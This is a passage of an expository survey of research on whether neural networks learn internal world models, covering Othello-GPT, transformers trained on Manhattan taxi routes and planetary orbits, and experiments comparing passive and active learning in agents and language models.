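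A causal edit tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, lets the network finish its calculation, and checks whether the predicted moves are legal on the new board. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it intervenes on the network instead of only observing it, which is Pearl's distinction between doing and seeing. The evidence covers only the situations in which the researcher tries the edit.

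### Othello from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on Othello, a game in which players turn over their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. They trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, and the network received no rules and no picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory can't explain this, because Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of them from the training data, the error rate on new games was still only 0.02 per cent.

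A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got the contents of a square wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, only a little better than on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the activations so that this probe classified a single disc as the other colour, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

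The linear probe did badly because the researchers had trained it to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a linear probe can read this information. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a simple linear edit to this representation also changes the predicted moves. A probe may therefore fail because the researchers chose the wrong categories, even if the network represents the board.

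Researchers still disagree about what Othello-GPT learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that found it had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb instead of one coherent model. But Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

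The two views are partly compatible, because a network could work out an accurate board by applying many local rules. The difference would matter mainly in unusual positions, where the rules might conflict or none might apply. High average accuracy on ordinary games doesn't show how the network handles those positions.

### When legal moves prove little

A network can also predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a variant of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal choice. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

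Most boards also have the same legal next moves. If the first column is empty on one board and holds three discs on another, both boards allow a disc there next. To tell them apart by their legal moves, you would have to drop 998 discs into that column, because the second board has room for only 997.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent. Their compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two orders of play that produce the same board. The same continuations are possible after both sequences, so the network should accept the same ones. Their distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states. A continuation separates two states if it is possible from one but not the other. Recall is the share of these separating continuations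 that the network also treats as separating. Precision is the share of the continuations the network treats as separating that really are. The random Connect-4 program has a recall of zero because it accepts every continuation after every sequence.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

They applied the tests to networks trained on taxi routes. The true world model was a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route began with the names of its origin and destination, followed by compass directions such as "N", "NE" and "E", and an end marker. The networks learned to predict the next token from these sequences alone, without access to the map.

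The researchers took the origins and destinations of real taxi journeys and generated three sets of routes between them. The first set contained the shortest routes, the second contained the shortest routes after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to mimic traffic, and the third contained random walks that eventually reached the destination. By the usual measures, all three networks trained on these sets had learned the map.

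| Training routes | Top prediction is legal | Probe reads the current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time for new pairs of origins and destinations. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination ahead, it usually treated them as if they allowed different continuations. Even the random-walk network did this about half the time.

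Vafa and colleagues had each network produce 6,400 routes and wrote a program to draw the map those routes implied. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route couldn't otherwise be followed. The random-walk network's map was full of streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate and drew a map from those. That map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network did not simply have a good map and make occasional mistakes.

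They then forced the taxi to make detours. At each step, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability, always leaving a route to the destination. This table shows how often the whole route was valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
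| Shortest, altered lengths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

Unlike a driver with a map, the networks trained on the shortest routes mostly couldn't recover from a wrong turn. This fits the account of compounding error, since their training data contained hardly any wrong turns.

The same tests gave similar results for Othello and seating puzzles. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, but the version trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues settled the arrangement, but its compression score for partly specified arrangements was only 0.21.

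### A faithful map inside the random-walk network

The 2024 tests mostly examined the networks' outputs. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the inside of the random-walk network and reaches a different conclusion about its map.

Researchers averaged the model's activations from many moments when the taxi was at a particular intersection, then subtracted the average for all intersections. The result is a direction, a list of 1,600 numbers, that represents that intersection. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they checked which intersection's direction best matched the current activations. This gave the right intersection 99.7 per cent of the time.

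The researchers tested whether the network used these directions by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at an intersection one block south of its destination, so the right move is north. The researchers subtract the direction for that intersection and add the one for another intersection, one block west of the destination. If the network uses the position it encodes, it should now choose east. The network made the move that suited the new position in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 8 per cent when the researchers used the directions of random intersections and none without an edit. Across the whole map, the edit worked in more than half of the trials for 94 per cent of the intersections they could test.

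The researchers also tested whether the network represents the streets between intersections. In the steering test, they inserted the direction representing one intersection into the network, gave it a move such as "N", and measured which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. Probes trained to predict the next intersection for each possible move were right 89.2 per cent of the time, even when the taxi was at intersections left out of their training.

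Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more than the steering test as a measure of how well a network represents the streets. As they trained a smaller network for longer, its steering score fell while its probe score and its driving improved. The steering test gives the network only one previous position, but the network normally uses several, so a low score can come from the artificial set-up.

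The network also has a "goal compass", a pattern of activity that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. Setting it to a chosen direction made the taxi drive that way, with a typical error of 18 degrees. Removing it left more than 99 per cent of moves legal, but the taxi reached only 23 per cent of distant destinations instead of 94 per cent. The network therefore has partly separate mechanisms for choosing a legal street and for choosing one that leads to the destination.

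### How a good map produces bad turns

Beckmann and colleagues tested the network on "stress rides" between randomly chosen origins and destinations, like those used to draw the strange map. It reached its destination on 81 per cent of these rides but still made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent.

The mistakes come from how the network stores positions. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions that lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. Suppose the signal for the correct intersection has a strength of 400, and another intersection's direction overlaps with it by 0.65. The wrong intersection then gets a signal of 260, and random disturbance would have to add more than 140 to make it the stronger signal. If the correct signal weakens to 200, the wrong one falls to 130, and a disturbance of just over 70 is enough. The network may then produce a turn that exists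 at the wrong intersection but not at the correct one.

Many of the network's confusions between intersections are harmless because the turn it chooses is often legal at both. Intersections that allow the same moves tend to have similar directions in the network's internal representation, so it groups places by their affordances. The network also keeps a running estimate of its position based on its last several positions, which often corrects the error within a few steps.

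The harmful confusions happen mostly on rides unlike those in training. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, while stress rides started 32 moves away. The position signal became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such moments made up only 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of stress rides, but they accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves. This may also help explain the strange map, because the network's mistakes were concentrated in particular conditions, whereas those in the comparison map were scattered at random.

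In just over half of the illegal moves, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal. In about a quarter, the right intersection had the strongest signal, but signals for others still pushed the network towards an illegal turn. The remaining cases mostly involved a signal to give up and stop, and a lot of disturbance. Removing the disturbance cut the probability of an illegal move by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure, and strengthening the correct signal also helped. Edits of the same size in random directions had far less effect, which is good evidence that the researchers found the cause.

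When each step had a 75 per cent chance of a forced detour, the network made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent of 10,000 rides and reached its destination on 63.6 per cent. A single forced turn weakened the position signal no more than a turn the network chose itself. But the signal faded when repeated detours drove the taxi far from its destination along very unlikely routes.

Low compression scores don't necessarily mean that a network represents position incorrectly. For each of 146 pairs of routes, the researchers could read the same, correct intersection from the network after both routes, even for the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved only the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the position they read from the network was still correct in nearly all cases. A low score can therefore result from long, difficult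 continuations. A similar explanation might apply to GPT-4's low score on the seating puzzles, but nobody has examined GPT-4 in this way.

### Where the original criticism holds

The reanalysis supports the claim of a map in only one of the three original networks. The researchers found much less when they used the same methods on the other two.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest, altered lengths | Random walks |
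|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections that the averaged directions identify at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection read correctly by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

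So the network that was best at finding the shortest routes had a reasonable sense of direction but a poor map. The likely reason is that efficient drivers use only a few of the ways to reach a place, whereas random walkers arrive by many, often from the wrong side. A lack of data doesn't seem to explain the poor map. The network trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk network and processed more training tokens, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion, yet its map was no better.

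Edits matter because the direction from which a probe can best read a position is evidently not always the one the network uses. In one comparison on the shortest-route network, a trained probe read the taxi's position correctly 92 per cent of the time. But when the researchers used the probe's directions to change that position inside the network, it made the right move in only 20.5 per cent of trials. The averaged directions read the position correctly only 54 per cent of the time, but using them to change it produced the right move in 35.5 per cent of trials.

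### What a model learns from a few examples

By 2025, Vafa and colleagues had developed another test, based on how a network learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is how it tends to generalize beyond its examples. If a network has learned a world model, the way it generalizes on a new task should follow that model's states.

Suppose a piece moves left and right along a row of five squares, and a network has learned to predict its moves. The researchers randomly assign each square a 0 or a 1, then train the network further on a few sequences of moves, each labelled with the 0 or 1 of the square where it ended. They repeat this with many random assignments, starting from the original network each time. If the network represents the piece's position, it should give the same answer for any two sequences that end on the same square. For sequences that end on different squares, its answers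 should agree only as often as expected by chance. The researchers score the network on each requirement from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

On the five-square task, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for keeping different states apart, although its predicted moves were always legal. On Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same measures. It was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. Other networks, trained to output the whole board, often produced boards with wrong discs but the correct set of legal moves.

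This could mean the networks learn only as much of the board as they need for the next move. The taxi results suggest that grouping by legal moves may instead be an early stage of learning. A small taxi network identified the legal moves at most intersections well before it could reliably tell the intersections apart. It still grouped them by legal moves after learning a detailed map.

The Othello scores are also hard to interpret. An untrained transformer matched the trained one at treating the same state alike and beat it at separating different states, scoring 0.71 and 0.84 respectively. But the trained transformer was better at predicting which colour had more discs on the board, with 96 per cent accuracy against 75 per cent for the untrained one. Training had therefore taught it something useful about the board that the scores don't measure.

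### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

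F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

The researchers tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law from its predictions in every sample.

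The strange formulas show that the transformer's predictions were wrong, but not that it was calculating a double cosine, because the search program has to return some formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

The task was also harder than it sounds, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so you can't work out the force on it from its motion alone. The researchers allowed for this by providing the true force at two points in each test system. They also trained a version of the transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

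The researchers tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text included material about Newton. They gave the models a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were also poor. The test covered only five solar systems, but it suggests that a model can have a law in its training text and still not recognise a case of it in unlabelled numbers.

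In reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original transformer failed largely because of how its data was encoded. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token, so before training the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones. Training gave it only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have learned the law of gravity.

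New transformers were given the planets' coordinates as ordinary numbers. In the first attempts, small errors built up, and the predicted planets soon fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, because it gave the models practice at recovering from errors.

What the networks then represented depended on how many past positions they could use. When they could use the last 100, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When they could use only the last two, the probe could read the force better than the shape. Two positions are enough for Newton's method but too few to fit an ellipse.

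Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits than the original experiment. They also probed the networks without editing their internal states, so we don't know how the networks used the force. But their result makes the original failure less surprising, because the networks with longer context, which represented ellipses, also predicted orbits more accurately. Training that rewards only accurate predictions of the next position therefore doesn't push a network beyond Kepler's ellipses to represent the force, which it needs only for a different task.

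### Whether feedback would have helped

The random-walk taxi network has a good model that its behaviour only partly reveals, a possibility that the theorem about general agents leaves open. A wrong turn is just as wrong for the user whatever its cause, but the cause matters for repairing the network and predicting when it will fail.

After the first token, the network gets no independent evidence of where the taxi is. Its input includes any turns the researchers force on it, but no street signs or landmarks. It has to calculate the taxi's position from the moves so far, as a walker would with her eyes shut, and it gets no outside signal if it loses track.

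A driver who could read a street sign at each corner would probably make fewer such mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving the taxi network location readings as input, but Beckmann and colleagues did something similar. After every move, they added the direction for the taxi's true position to the network's activations, without retraining it.

| Test | Without the correction | With it |
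|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reached the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The correction prevented about two thirds of the failures on stress rides, but only about a quarter of those on detour rides. Feedback on position would probably have corrected many of the network's errors, but not all. The experiment could overstate the benefit, because the researchers put a perfect reading directly into the network in a form it already used. A network with real sensors would have to learn to interpret them, and they would sometimes be wrong. The experiment could also understate the benefit, because a network trained with position readings might learn to use them better than this one could.

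Smaller networks trained for longer on the same random walks were also more reliable, without feedback. Their maps were similar in quality to the larger network's, but they lost their position at most about a third as often. They reached the destination on about 78 per cent of detour rides, more than the larger network did even with the correction. All of these networks learned passively, from fixed records.

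The experiments on routes, orbits and board games mostly used small networks, each trained on one kind of data. The largest taxi network had 1.5 billion parameters, and its world had a fixed set of places, where the same move from the same place always led to the same result. The network also learned from 91 million wandering routes that together covered nearly every intersection. Text about kitchens is much less complete, and the same push doesn't always move a cup the same way. These results show that a network can learn an accurate map of a simple world without acting in it, but not how much of the physical world a large language model has mapped.

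## Training experiments that vary how the learner gets its data

The taxi networks learned maps of very different quality when trained on shortest routes and on random walks, although both datasets were fixed records. A comparison of active and passive learners can therefore mislead if the two also see different events. With artificial learners, researchers can keep the network the same and change who chose the actions, whether the record includes those actions, or what the network predicts. Most studies change more than one of these at once.

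### Learning to experiment from a record

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to do science just by reading about earlier experiments. They used a game with five variables, A to E, in which some variables affect others and the links change every round. The player first gets five moves, each of which sets one variable and shows what happens to the rest. The player then has to make a given variable as large as possible. An expert program tested every variable once and then made the best move. The agent learned only by predicting the expert's moves.

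D never affected E in the training records, even indirectly, but in the test rounds E depended mainly on D. The agent ran its own experiments, used the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best ones than those made by simple rules such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value of E. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to test only the five marked as relevant, even when it had never seen the expert test that combination.

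The agent needed to be able to act after training. It did much worse when the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing. It also needed varied training records. Agents generalised less well from 428 patterns of links than from the original 1,277, and poorly from 195.

This case favoured passive learning because the expert had no private information. The agent could see in full the experiments through which the expert discovered the links, so the conditions for self-delusion were absent.

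In a second game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for picking the odd one out on whichever feature counted in that round. It could change an object's features to find out which feature counted. Agents learned this game much better if they also had to predict short explanations, such as that shape counted and this object was uniquely square. Explanations helped even in a version where the rewarded object was always unique in all three features, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which one mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and likewise for texture.

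Lampinen and colleagues also gave four written examples of the game to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. Only two of the game's three features ever counted in the examples. The model could work out when the third one counted, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. If the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, the model did far worse when the feature that never counted in them was texture, the last one tested.

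In these experiments, the learner couldn't choose its data during training but could afterwards. The results show that this can work, but not how it compares with active learning, because the researchers didn't train an active learner on the same games. They say that passive learning may not be as good, and cite evidence from people, animals and machines that active learning can be much more efficient.

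### One child's camera

A learner can also receive sensory input without controlling it. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match frames with transcripts of what adults were saying at the time. When given a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the same recordings, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

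The network therefore connected some words with the appearance of the things they name, without moving or wanting anything. But its data still depended on the actions of the child, who turned towards things and picked them up, and of adults, who often talked about what the child was attending to. Like the passenger in the kitten carousel, the network didn't receive the commands behind the child's movements. The study can't show whether a network that controlled the camera would have learned faster, and a picture test doesn't measure whether a network can predict what a ball will do when someone pushes it.

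### Records in which the actions vary

Learning to predict the results of actions from recorded data is harder when the people recorded nearly always did the same thing. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that generate video of what a robot will see after a given command. Networks trained on expert demonstrations tend to ignore the command and show the task succeeding, as it usually did for the expert.

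Their measure of how much a set of data reveals about actions is the conditional mutual information between the action and what follows it:

I = average of D[p(s′ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ | s)].

Here s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is the next situation. D is the same divergence as in the free energy formula. Suppose a robot can push a block left or right, and each direction always has its own result. If the record contains equal numbers of left and right pushes, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. If an expert pushed left 99 times in 100, I is only about 0.06. A network that ignored the command and always predicted the result of a left push would be right 99 per cent of the time on the expert's data.

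Bateman and colleagues proved that a model's predictions can gain at most I from knowing the action. The proof compares the model and the environment on the same mix of situations and actions. It doesn't rule out that a network trained on an expert's narrow data will generalise correctly to other actions, so this has to be tested by experiment.

One set of experiments used a small grid world of four rooms. Random actions gave the best training data when each episode could begin anywhere in the grid. They were much less useful when every episode began at the same point, because they rarely led far from it.

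The other set used a simulated robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. The researchers started with 3,000 expert episodes and added 500 episodes from various sources. One source was a program designed to find actions with distinctive effects and situations that were rare in the existing data. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the arm's or block's true position in the image the predictions covered. The last column averages the lower of the two scores when another program pushed the block away from its target.

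| Training data | Arm, ordinary attempts | Block, ordinary attempts | Pushing the block away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.147 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 expert, 500 with recoveries from mistakes | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.169 |
| 3,000 expert, 500 actively chosen | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.165 |
| 3,000 with recoveries | 0.315 | 0.422 | 0.226 |
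| 3,000 with recoveries, 500 actively chosen | 0.511 | 0.417 | 0.223 |

Predictions of the arm improved more with 500 well-chosen episodes than with 297,000 extra expert ones. The well-chosen episodes helped less with predicting the block. When the task was to push the block away, the best data came from 3,000 episodes with recoveries, which had not been chosen to address the network's gaps.

The video network was passive throughout. A separate program collected the episodes and the network then learned from the finished set, so the result doesn't show an advantage for active learners. The researchers had selected the 500 episodes to complement the expert data, yet the same episodes also improved a network that started from the recovery data. When the collecting program used its first selection rule for all 500 episodes, the results were at least as good on all three kinds of test as when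 it updated the rule after each batch. The improvement came from a record of varied actions together with the commands, and apparently something other than the learner can perform those actions.

All of this took place in simulation, where a learner can try odd movements without risk. A simulator also lets a system try several actions from exactly the same starting point, as *OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does. The system measures how badly the network currently predicts each result and uses those errors to decide which attempts to continue and train on. It also trains the network to tell the result of the chosen action from the result of an alternative. Without such training, a network may ignore a command to look up while walking because its training videos rarely combined the two. Miao and colleagues report that their system made networks follow commands more accurately. Because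 it changes the training objective as well as the choice of data, the overall improvement doesn't show how much came from choosing data based on the network's errors.

### Predicting moves before playing for reward

Language models can also learn to predict the results of their actions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, mainly on small models playing puzzle games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and in FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid of ice while avoiding holes.

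The model first played the games itself. At each turn, it described the board, planned a move and predicted the next board. The researchers then replaced its descriptions and predictions with the true boards and trained it on the corrected records. Next, they trained it to win using ordinary reinforcement learning. They also added coordinates to the text, such as "Player (P) is at (4,3)", because the model interpreted rows of symbols very poorly. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

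| Training | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, at least one success in eight | FrozenLake, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 47.3% | 17.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with coordinates | 52.7% | 53.9% | 27.6% |
| Prediction training, then reinforcement learning with coordinates | 59.8% | 69.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more likely to win on its first attempt but less likely to win at least once in eight attempts. Training had made its play less varied. The model collected its own data in this condition, so being on-policy did not guarantee useful variety.

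Most of the rise in Sokoban success from 25.6 to 59.8 per cent came from adding the coordinates, and prediction training contributed the last 7 points. Prediction training mattered more for winning at least once in eight attempts, and much more in FrozenLake. It also helped in Sokoban without the coordinates, raising success from 25.6 to 36.3 per cent. That gain disappeared when the researchers removed the prediction of the next board but kept the written plan.

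When the researchers trained the model on its own uncorrected descriptions and predictions, its success rate fell to 39.2 per cent, well below its rate with coordinates alone. A physical robot would have no simulator to give it the true state, so it would have to estimate the state from its sensors.

The experiment is less informative about whether the data should come from the learner. Training on records of random moves led to only 20.2 per cent success, but the researchers had also replaced the model's reasoning in those records with one fixed sentence about pushing the box to the target, which may partly explain the low score. They didn't try records from another competent player, which would have been the closest test of whether a model learns better from its own experience than from someone else's. Each result comes from a single training run. Training on Sokoban did not improve play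 in FrozenLake.

### Training on the wrong outcomes

A model that acts better after learning to predict may have benefited from the predictions or just from the extra training. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by giving some models the wrong outcomes to predict.

The experiment used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. A 7-billion-parameter model read recorded situations and actions, then predicted the game's next report. It got a reward if its prediction was close enough to a target. In one condition, the target was the true report. In another, it was a real report from a different moment, so the target after opening a microwave might be a description of a shelf. In a third, a coin toss decided the reward. The researchers then tested the model on the household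 tasks, though none of this training had rewarded it for completing them.

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin tosses | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched outcomes made the model's predictions much worse but kept 89 per cent of the improvement in single attempts. Even training on coin tosses kept 73 per cent. In these tests, the game supplied a list of permitted actions. Without the list, the model trained on true outcomes completed fewer tasks than the other two trained models.

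Part of the explanation is that the untrained model failed to carry out any action on 63 per cent of its turns in the game, often because its command was malformed or impossible at that point. After any of the three kinds of training, the model failed on fewer than 20 per cent of turns. The trained models also got stuck in loops less often and compared alternatives more often before acting. A random reward doesn't favour these habits, and Che and colleagues don't establish how training with one produced them.

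Another control makes the link between prediction and action look even weaker. The researchers shuffled the rewards among a model's answers to the same question. For the model trained on mismatched outcomes, this raised its prediction accuracy from 27 to 50 per cent, while its success at the tasks fell slightly.

The audit changes what the model learns about the effects of actions while keeping the rest of the training almost the same, which makes it a better test of action-conditioned prediction than most. It doesn't test whether a learner needs to control the actions it learns from, since a different model collected the recorded transitions. It also doesn't examine the method used by Chen and colleagues, whose Sokoban results seem to point the other way, since false information did real harm there. The difference may come from the games. ALFWorld describes kitchens in ordinary English,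 and the model could already predict nearly half of the outcomes correctly. Sokoban boards were almost unreadable to the model, so it had much more to learn from true information about them.

### Consulting the predictions

A model can also learn to predict well without using its predictions. Che and colleagues trained and tested a single network that was not required to use its predictions when choosing an action. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a step that uses the model's predictions to choose actions.

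Their agent, also playing ALFWorld, proposed four actions at each turn. A second network predicted what the game would report after each one, and a third estimated the chance of completing the task from there. The agent took the action with the highest estimate. When it instead took the action it had proposed most often, it completed 56.9 per cent of the tasks. With predictions from a network that had no training on the game, it completed 61.7 per cent. Training that network on 48,000 transitions from the agent's own play raised the figure to 66.4 per cent, and replacing the predictions with true outcomes from the simulator raised it to 70.4 per cent.

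More accurate predictions therefore improved the agent's choices when it had to use them. The trained network was almost perfect at predicting reports that followed from what the agent had already seen. When the action revealed new objects, as when the agent opened a cupboard, the network got only 26 per cent of reports exactly right. More skill at prediction could not make up for the agent not having seen those objects.

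Gao and colleagues then used these comparisons to train the agent, so that it could later act without the other two networks. One round of this training raised its success from 57.1 to 65.3 per cent. Training on the same situations with its own most frequent proposals as the right answers made no difference, so extra practice doesn't explain the gain from that round. In their full method, the agent and the prediction network learned together, and success reached 87.5 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent for standard reinforcement learning with a similar amount of play. But the full method adds several training signals, so this gain can't be attributed to better prediction alone. The researchers also didn't compare a prediction network trained on the agent's own transitions with one trained on another agent's.

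### Imitation, practice and forgetting

The most common comparison of passive and on-policy data in language models is between supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates recorded answers, and reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained models both ways on tasks that included following directions through city streets. The models gave their turns as compass directions during training, but had to use "left" and "right" when tested under a new rule. Accuracy under the new rule started at 80.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8 per cent, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

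That difference is large, but the two methods differ in more than who produced the data. In reinforcement learning, the model also gets feedback on which of its answers were wrong, whereas the recorded answers include only good ones. Reinforcement learning also had to follow some imitation training, because without that training the model could not reliably produce answers in the required format.

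*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) came closer to isolating the cause for a related problem, models' loss of old abilities as they learn new ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than models trained by supervised fine-tuning that had learned the new task equally well. Learning from wrong answers did not seem to explain the difference, since a method that used only the model's own correct answers also caused little forgetting, while one that used wrong answers from a fixed dataset caused more.

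The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from its original answers, measured with the same divergence as before. A task often has many correct answers, and a model that learns from its own attempts tends to end up with ones it was already likely to give. An expert's recorded answers may be quite different.

Shenfeld and his co-authors tested this with a small network that had to label images of even digits with any even digit and images of odd digits with any odd digit. Because many sets of labels were correct, they could calculate which one would change the network least. Training the network to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A fixed set of answers can therefore work as well as practice if learning it changes the learner little enough. Nobody can calculate that set in advance for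 a large language model, but letting the model make its own attempts is a practical way to get close to it.

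## Tests of language models in unfamiliar environments

A trained language model acting in an unfamiliar environment has to find out how the environment works and keep track of it without changing its weights. Researchers tested this ability in 2026 with text games, computer tasks and puzzles.

### Exploring without a task

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put agents in three text worlds with no task except to find out as much as they could in up to 100 steps. The worlds were a simulated science laboratory, a game in which players gather materials and work out recipes, and ALFWorld. The researchers had a list of things to discover in each world, such as places, objects and possible actions, and measured how much of the list each agent covered. They then gave each agent's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and checked whether the notes helped it complete tasks.

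| Explorer | Average coverage | Effect of its notes on task success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Reinforcement learning on tasks made both small models explore less. A reward for finishing tasks gives an agent no reason to open cupboards the task doesn't involve. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B stopped within about 12 steps on average in every world.

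Ye and colleagues therefore alternated task training with training that rewarded coverage. Qwen3-4B then completed 77.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 73.9 per cent after task training alone. When it could also explore before each task, it completed 79.5 per cent, while the version trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first. In failed attempts, agents trained only on tasks never recovered from an error, while agents with exploration training recovered 20 per cent of the time. However, the reward requires a list of what there is to find, and nobody has such a list for a truly unknown environment.

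Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly everything, so a model that starts with passive pretraining can become a thorough explorer. The study can't show which part of its later training was responsible.

### Finding the answer and ignoring it

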